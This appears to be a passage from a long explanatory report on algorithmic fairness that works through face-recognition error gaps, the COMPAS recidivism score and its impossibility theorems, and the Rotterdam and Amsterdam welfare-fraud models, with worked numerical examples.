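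*Gender Shades* prompted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, to examine demographic differences in face recognition itself, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In 2019 NIST reported its tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When the algorithms compared two pictures, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. This supports the training-data explanation, because developers in Asia probably used more Asian faces, but NIST couldn't confirm it without seeing their training data. The algorithms also varied a great deal, and the most accurate ones tended to have smaller demographic differences.

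In NIST's continuing tests, large differences between groups remain even among the best systems. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists article on the top-performing system as of March 2025, which had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio can be this large even when both rates are tiny, so it doesn't show how often either group was wrongly matched. But buying the most accurate system evidently doesn't guarantee equal error rates. The British police were using an older version of Cognitec's software, released in 2020 and updated several times since, according to Biometric Update.

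### Keeping the data and changing the technique

In 2020 a program for sharpening blurred faces turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He argued that the same program trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru and others objected that this ignored the choices of the people who build the systems. Researchers can test a strong version of LeCun's claim, that bias lies only in the data, by training models on the same examples with different techniques. If the gap between groups changes, the data can't be its only cause.

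Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov ran such experiments in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a model's behaviour reveals very little about whether any one person's record was in its training data. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the change in the weights that would reduce the error on that example. It then averages these gradients and adjusts the weights. Private training adds two steps:

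1. It shortens any gradient g that is longer than a limit S, replacing it with g × S/|g|.
2. It adds random noise to the total before adjusting the weights.

These steps limit any one person's influence on the model, but they can also reduce the influence of a small group that the model handles badly. Suppose a batch contains 95 examples from a large group, each with a gradient of length 1, and 5 from a small group, each with a gradient of length 10 because the model makes bigger errors on them. The small group supplies 50 of the total length of 145, or 34%. If each gradient's length is limited to 1, the small group supplies 5 of 100, or 5%. The added noise can then obscure much of what remains.

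Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this pattern in several tasks. A network they trained to classify faces by gender was already less accurate for darker-skinned faces, and private training widened the gap. When they removed most of the 8s from a standard collection of handwritten digits, private training reduced accuracy more for 8s than for the other digits. Private training also lowers overall accuracy, but the average understates the loss for a small group because most test cases come from larger groups.

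Pruning makes a neural network smaller by deleting weights, typically those closest to zero, so that it can run faster or fit on a phone. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues trained many pruned and unpruned networks on the same pictures and looked for images on which the two kinds typically disagreed. Overall accuracy changed little, but pruning did much more damage on a small set of images, many of them unusual or hard even for people to classify.

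*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) examined the effects of pruning on networks trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. The extra errors from pruning fell disproportionately on underrepresented groups, including blond men, who make up about 0.85% of the training pictures. This effect is easy to miss in overall accuracy. If the error rate for blond men rose from 60% to 80% and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.17 percentage points.

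In these experiments, the gaps changed although the training examples stayed the same, so bias doesn't come only from the data. The data still matter, because both techniques did the most harm to groups that were rare in the data or hard to classify, and more examples of those groups would probably have reduced the harm. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), Hooker argues that developers should also pay attention to technique, because they can rarely collect data that represent every group well.

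Better techniques can also reduce the damage. Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) that models trained first on public images, and then privately on sensitive ones, could have gaps between groups no larger than those of ordinary models. In face recognition, Samuel Dooley and colleagues kept the training data fixed and searched for better network designs and training settings. Some of the networks they found were both more accurate and fairer than standard ones (*Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, 2023).

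None of these studies examined Cognitec's software, and there is no public evidence that pruning or private training caused its errors. But the laboratory's test shows how much a choice made after training can matter. With the same network and photographs, the false positive rate for Black women ranged from 71.6% to zero depending on the match threshold.

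## COMPAS: equal accuracy and unequal errors in predicting reoffending

American courts use a score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. When police run a face search, a right answer already exists, so better software can reduce mistakes for every group. Nobody can be nearly as sure what a person will do over the next two years, so some mistakes are unavoidable. COMPAS set off a dispute over how to count these mistakes by group.

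COMPAS is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a consulting firm now part of the software company Equivant, first developed it in 1998. According to The New Atlantis' *Algorithmic Injustice*, Northpointe takes some information from criminal records and the rest from a questionnaire. Defendants have to say, for example, how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and whether they agree that "A hungry person has a right to steal." Race is not an input. The result is a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending within two years.

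Judges use such scores to decide whether to jail people before trial, and whether to send convicted people to prison or grant them parole. The tools' makers say the tools are meant only to suggest who might suit an alternative to prison. But judges have cited high scores at sentencing, and some told reporters that they gave longer sentences because of the scores.

Northpointe reported in 2008 that COMPAS was 68% accurate, meaning that a randomly chosen reoffender would have a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Northpointe's study cited a rule of thumb that 70% is satisfactory, but didn't compare COMPAS with judges working without it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites research in which people with no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

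### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the investigation *Machine Bias*. Its reporters had obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and checked whether police arrested the person for a new crime within two years.

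In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) applied ProPublica's filters to the data, which left 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. The table combines results from that paper with false negative rates from The New Atlantis. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were rated low-risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
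| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a high score, while white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

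Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Similar shares of the Black and white defendants whom COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend, a property called predictive parity. Other researchers found that the score was also calibrated by race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. The rates in the table imply that overall accuracy was similar too, at about 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

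Both sides described the score correctly, but they divided the same wrong flags by different totals, as in the invented loan example. Northpointe's measure suits a judge, who knows the score and has to predict whether the defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's measure matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it gives the chance that the score will wrongly count against them.

ProPublica's data contained an error, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai credit Matias Barenstein with finding. The reporters left out people they couldn't follow for two years, unless those people had already reoffended. This makes reoffending look more common than it was, so the base rates and the last row of the table are probably too high. The error can't explain the gap in false positive rates, because that calculation uses only people who did not reoffend.

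### Why the error rates could not all be equal

Chouldechova showed that the gap follows from Northpointe's own measure of fairness. Let p be the base rate, the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of reoffenders the score flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) be the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) can then be derived from these in three steps.

1. Out of N people, p × N reoffend, and the score correctly flags p × N × TPR of them.
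2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore p × N × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing it by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people each, 60% of those flagged reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the score flags 60% of reoffenders (a TPR of 0.6). In the group with a base rate of 50%, the score correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 40%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 17%. The false positive rates have to differ because the base rates differ while PPV and TPR are the same.

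A designer can equalise the false positive rates by giving up one of the other equalities. In Broward County, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping PPV at the white level would raise the Black false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ between groups, for example by setting a separate cutoff for each.

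The effect of the unequal errors depends on how courts use the scores. If every high score added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve, on average, about 2.6 months more than white defendants who were not going to reoffend (12 × 0.22). Among defendants who were going to reoffend, the gap would be 2.4 months (12 × 0.20). If courts instead responded to high scores with treatment or help finding work, Black defendants would get more of that help.

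Judges may also treat defendants with the same risk score differently, which calibration can't prevent. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of risk assessment in Virginia, where judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same score.

### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity concerns scores that a cutoff has turned into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

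- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. To see why, let a be the average score of people who do not reoffend and b the average score of people who do. The balance conditions make a and b the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so

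p = (1 − p) × a + p × b, and therefore p = a/(1 + a − b).

For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the group's base rate must be 43%. Two groups with the same a and b must therefore have the same base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 0 and b is 1, because 1 + a − b is then zero and the formula is undefined.

Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only in situations close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including a judge's private estimates, so replacing COMPAS with human judgment would not avoid it.

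Neither result shows that COMPAS was fair, or that its errors were as equal as they could have been. Better predictions shrink the gap in false positive rates. If PPV and TPR were both 0.9 in the example above, those rates would be 10% and 4% instead of 40% and 17%. The mathematics also takes the base rates as given, so it doesn't show whether they are accurate or how they came to differ.

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one condition over another. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make a stronger objection, that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is “mistaking the map for the territory”. Their objection is sound if some of the three conditions have little to do with fairness, and that became the next subject of dispute.

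### The cost of equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what a court would give up by equalising the errors. They assumed that the court wants to prevent violent crime but also regards every detention as a harm. The best risk threshold is then the same for every race and, as with the medical alarm, depends on how the court weighs the two harms. A court willing to detain up to four people to prevent one violent crime should set the threshold at 25%.

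They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime, using data on 3,377 Broward County defendants but leaving out race. They then compared a single threshold with the best rules that met various fairness requirements. Every rule detained 30% of defendants. In the table, "low-risk" defendants are those the single threshold would have released.

| Requirement | Detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by people released |
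|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. A model that did not use race and was designed only for public safety thus produced much the same disparity that ProPublica had found in COMPAS.

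The best way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different risk threshold for each race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an ideal threshold of 25% and equalising thresholds of 17% and 31%. It assigns the lower one to Black defendants, but this looks like a misprint, because white defendants face the stricter rule in the paper's discussion. With the two thresholds swapped, a court would jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

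Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups. Low-risk white defendants would go to jail for no good reason. Since people usually commit violent crimes against someone they know, most of the victims of the high-risk Black defendants would be Black.

The argument depends on the assumption that detention harms everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants may do more harm to society, which could justify a higher threshold for them. The estimates also compare only rules that jail 30% of defendants. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, a court could instead spend money on supervision or services for the people it releases. The table can't show how much crime that would prevent.

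### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

A group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on the threshold, so a higher rate does not necessarily show that a court holds that group to a stricter standard. The philosopher Brian Hedden made this point in 2021 with an example about coins. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes into one of two rooms. A program reads the label, reports that chance as its score, and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. It uses the best possible evidence about each coin and does not take the room into account, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

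Suppose room A has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. If the tosses come out exactly in proportion, half the coins in each room land heads. The program wrongly predicts heads for one of the ten coins that land tails in A and four of the ten in B, so its false positive rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. The false negative rates are also 10% and 40%, and a prediction of heads is right 90% of the time in A but only 60% in B.

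The base rates are equal here, so the impossibility theorem doesn't rule out meeting all three of its conditions. The program could meet them by ignoring the labels and giving every coin a score of 50%, but it would then be useless. Hedden concludes that calibration within groups is the only one of the eleven criteria he considered that fairness might require.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show that trying to equalise false positive rates can reward making predictions worse. In their model of violent crime in Broward County, predictions were about as good for Black defendants as for white ones. They made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together, and the false positive rate for Black defendants fell. It matched the rate for white defendants when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random, so the rule jailed people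 largely by chance rather than because they were especially dangerous.

Harsher policing can also lower the false positive rate. If a score wrongly flags 450 of 1,000 people who will not reoffend, the rate is 45%. Police could halve it to 22.5% by arresting another 1,000 harmless people for minor drug offences, if the score rated them all low-risk. Nobody would be better off, and the 450 would still have their high scores. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates doesn't track fairness at all. If so, the theorem describes a conflict between fairness and a measure that doesn't track it.

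The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended error rates as a measure of fairness in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness concerns how the judge should treat people. Every threshold strikes a balance between wrongly punishing some people and wrongly sparing others. A harsher balance for one group suggests, but does not prove, that the people who chose the rule care less about that group's wrongly punished members.

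According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Babic and Johnson King propose that it is prima facie evidence of unfairness if the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups. In Broward County, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, but about three for every four among white defendants.

This test is less sensitive to base rates than a comparison of false positive rates. In the example with PPV and TPR of 0.6, the score produces 200 false positives and 200 false negatives in one group and 120 of each in the other, so it passes even though the false positive rates are 40% and 17%. COMPAS fails mainly because it flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. A defender can answer that a single cutoff will produce such a gap whenever more people in one group have high scores,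 even if nobody cares less about that group.

The label on each of Hedden's coins gives its true chance of landing heads, whereas COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from whatever facts Northpointe chose to collect. Such an estimate can be calibrated and still discriminatory. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and announces that anyone with a risk above 30% will be jailed. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the only people jailed are the Black defendants scored at 40%.

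A score that is calibrated between one pair of groups also may not be calibrated between others. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that an imperfect score can't be calibrated for every group, and so doesn't mean the same thing for everyone. With COMPAS, for example, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A judge who treated these scores alike would jail some women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men who were released.

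Wisconsin deals with this by using separate scales for men and women. In State v. Loomis (2016), a defendant objected to the use of his sex, but the state's Supreme Court approved the practice, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. The court did not decide whether the practice violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The coin example does seem to show that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness. But they can still be evidence of unfairness, and Hellman's argument requires only that. A large gap is a reason to ask whether the score ignores useful information about one group, whether the threshold is too harsh, and whether the recorded outcomes are accurate. With COMPAS, the most serious doubt is about the accuracy of the recorded outcomes.

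### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, and usually who will commit a violent one, but the data only show whom the police arrested. Many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the police are more likely to catch offenders of one race, arrests distort the comparison between groups, much as medical costs distorted the hospital's comparison of illness.

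Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch half of the reoffenders in group A and three quarters in group B. The recorded reoffending rates will then be 20% and 30%. If these proportions hold at every level of risk, then among people with a 30% chance of arrest, 60% of those in group A will commit a crime (0.3 ÷ 0.5), but only 40% of those in group B (0.3 ÷ 0.75). A score that accurately predicts arrest will rate all of these people the same, and Northpointe's defenders checked calibration only against arrests.

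The evidence of such a distortion is strong for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people are an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. Researchers often use arrests for violent crime instead, since these are probably less biased. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel take this as a sign of a real difference in reoffending, which they attribute to past discrimination.

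Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that biased arrest data change the supposed downside of fairness. They trained a standard type of model on the COMPAS data and compared it with a version constrained to flag equal shares of each group. Their terms for the two kinds of mistake are inconsistent, but by the definitions in their conclusion, the constrained version wrongly called far fewer people high-risk. It made this mistake with 2 Black people, down from 63, and 1 other person, down from 27. However, it called 421 people low-risk whom police later rearrested, compared with 231 for the standard model.

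Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the usual view that the additional 190 people are a drawback of making the model fairer. They reply that the predictions for these people are wrong only about arrest. If the original model overstated Black defendants' risk because police arrest them too readily, a constraint that lowers the estimates may bring those estimates closer to the defendants' actual risk of committing crimes. Measured accuracy would then fall, while predictions of crime, which are what courts care about, would stay as good or improve.

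The reply succeeds against anyone who treats less accurate predictions of arrest as a loss of public safety, but it doesn't show that equalising the shares flagged does public safety no harm. Nothing ensures that such a rule corrects the estimates by the right amount, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that it could correct too much or too little. Their constrained model left only three wrongful flags, so it may have achieved equality largely by flagging hardly anyone. They also tested their own model instead of COMPAS, because the COMPAS formula is a trade secret.

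The reply is weaker against the estimates of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who counted only arrests for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute that Black people commit more violent crime, citing research that adjusts for poverty and neighbourhood conditions. But a score's error rates depend on how often people in each group actually reoffend, without adjusting for those conditions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. Without such figures, neither side can work out the effect on public safety.

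Even a complete record of crimes would leave out what people in jail would have done if released, just as the lender's test left out rejected applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that this can make a score look more accurate than it is. If many of the high-scoring people whom judges kept in jail would have committed no crime, their scores were wrong, but the data don't include those errors.

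If policing explained the whole difference in recorded base rates, the theorem's exception for equal base rates would apply, and calibration would no longer rule out balanced errors. A single threshold could still produce unequal error rates, as it did with the coins, if the spread of risk differed between the groups.

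## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to decide which errors should be equal before it relied on a model, whereas courts were already using COMPAS when researchers began to argue over that question. The city wanted a model to help choose which welfare applications to investigate, and it decided that wrongful flags should fall evenly on different groups. It corrected the model until wrongful flags were nearly even in testing. When it tried the model on new applicants, they were uneven again, but now fell more heavily on the groups that had been wrongly flagged less before the correction.

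### Rotterdam's model

Amsterdam had the example of Rotterdam, which had not taken such precautions. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to estimate which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were breaking the rules, and each year it selected about 1,000 of those with the highest scores for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data. The 315 inputs included age, sex, skill in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The code contained a script for checking whether some groups were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

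The journalists made two copies of the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and left everything else unchanged. The model flagged the women 1.25 times as often as the men. In similar tests, it flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch, and migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men. The journalists couldn't check whether the higher scores were accurate, because Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations.

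The model was not very accurate. Rotterdam's own evaluation rated it only 50% better than choosing people at random, and random checks had found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, often by mistake. If "50% better" means that 50% more of the people it flagged had broken a rule, about 68 of every 100 people flagged had done nothing wrong. Age was the most important input, and younger people scored higher, yet people under 27 made up only 0.4% of the training data (52 people), compared with about 7% of the city's welfare recipients.

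*Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by Rotterdam's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), warned that using low literacy as an input could bias the results. Rotterdam eventually ran other tests, found bias that it could not remove, and suspended the model in mid-2021. The model had therefore been out of use for well over a year before the journalists' 2023 exposé, which some accounts credit with stopping it.

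*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that reading the list of inputs would have been enough to predict the trouble. It traces the suspicion of single migrant mothers to Dutch welfare policy long before the model, and shows that when Rotterdam removed sex and language from the inputs in 2021, the city kept the number of children and a mother's age at her first birth. Checking the inputs takes little work and needs no data on outcomes, but Amsterdam found that a model can be unfair even when its inputs look harmless.

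### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of these parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

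When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworker's first look, flag fewer people, and find problems in a larger share of those it flagged. The city also made avoiding bias against vulnerable groups part of the model's specification.

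Smart Check used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, a possible proxy for ethnicity. Even ordinary financial data can lead to wrong predictions if it is out of date. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of a person who used to have too much money to qualify for welfare and whose file still lists the old amount.

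Amsterdam's model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution from each feature, and sometimes from a few pairs of features, then adds them up. An official can therefore see what raised a particular score. Rotterdam's model used 500 decision trees that each combined up to nine questions, so the effect of any one fact was hard to trace.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. A flag alone did not stop anyone's benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and a third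 made the decision.

The city assessed the model's likely effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam. The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project.

### Four measures of the same model

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

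| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the four measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who did not merit investigation, 53% for Dutch people and 40% for non-Dutch people. The base rates, or shares who did merit investigation, were therefore 47% and 60% in these data. Because they differed, an imperfect model could not have equalised every measure in the table.

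Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Its officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that all groups should share that burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Northpointe had defended COMPAS with a measure equivalent to the false discovery rate.

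The city's choice has a weakness, because the false positive share is measured against everyone in a group, including people whose applications did merit investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants (13.70 ÷ 40.29) and 26% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants who had made no mistake would still have been more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had made none.

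By the city's measure, the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

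Smart Check learned from cases that caseworkers had selected, yet its bias ran in the opposite direction to theirs. The way they selected cases could explain this. Suppose that there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and that 100 in each group have made serious errors. Caseworkers investigate 60 of those 100 in each group, along with 60 Dutch and 40 non-Dutch applicants who have made no errors. Among the people investigated, 50% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch have made errors. A model trained only on these cases will learn that facts more common among non-Dutch applicants predict errors, although the two groups are equally accurate. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it would fit what the city found.

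### Reweighting the past cases

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. Normally every case counts once. If a case has a weight of 1.2, a mistake on it counts 1.2 times. A common way to set the weights is as follows:

1. Count the past cases for each combination of group and label.
2. Calculate how many there would be if every group had the same share of investigation-worthy cases.
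3. Divide the second number by the first to get the weight, and train the model again.

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, 600 of them from people with a Western nationality, and that 53% of all the cases were investigation-worthy.

| | Actual cases | Cases if the shares were equal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 318 | 1.18 |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 282 | 0.85 |
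| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 212 | 0.82 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 188 | 1.34 |

After weighting, 53% of the cases in each group count as worth investigating, so inferring nationality from a person's address history does not improve the model's predictions. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights for the same four categories as in this example. The model never received anyone's nationality, but the developers needed that information to set the weights, as in Cofone's proposed remedy.

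In the city's tests, reweighting removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20% better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The city announced in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The correction widened other disparities that the city's chosen measure did not capture. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city missed this because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

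A better model can narrow every gap between the groups, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The impossibility theorem shows only that a model can't satisfy all the conditions at once when base rates differ. For example, among 1,000 people from each group, with the same base rates as before, a better model might correctly flag 300 Dutch and 380 non-Dutch people and wrongly flag 100 Dutch and 110 non-Dutch people.

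| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch | First model | Invented better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 9.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 2.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.4 points |

Reweighting, however, gives a model no new information about anybody, so it was always likely to move errors from some people to others. The journalists' description is more accurate about what happened in Amsterdam than about the mathematics.

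Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had warned that treating migrants as a whole equally would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. He expected the city to have trouble detecting such biases. Each additional characteristic also leaves fewer people in each group to test.

### The pilot of 2023

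The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The model met none of the main requirements in its specification. It flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and investigating them was hardly more likely to uncover a problem. Earlier tests had found a bias against non-Dutch applicants and men, but the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

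The training data provide a fairly convincing explanation for the increase in investigations. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on the first group will overestimate risk in the second. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of new applicants merit investigation, and that nothing else differs. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Among new applicants, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a real probability above 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

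The 7% is a rough guide because it counts the people caseworkers flagged, and caseworkers flagged some people wrongly and missed other problems. But the journalists also found many more false positives relative to false negatives in the pilot, which is consistent with a threshold that was too low. They think the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The mismatch between training cases and applicants can't account for it alone, because the first model had the same mismatch and the opposite bias. The city set the weights to offset a pattern in old cases, so reweighting may have overcorrected if that pattern was weaker among the 2023 applicants. This could explain the result for nationality, but it fits the result for women less well because the city didn't reweight by sex. The correction may still have affected women indirectly,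 as it affected parents.

Some of the change may also have been due to chance. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, or 22% more women than men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. The label could also have changed, because different employees may disagree about which applications are worth investigating. None of these explanations for the reversal has been proved.

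*An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) recommended checking for bias regularly during both design and use. Amsterdam's pilot supports that recommendation. If the city had relied on its tests from before the pilot, it would have kept describing the model as fairer than its caseworkers.

### What the journalists could and could not check

European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This allowed far more scrutiny than most governments permit, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the results.

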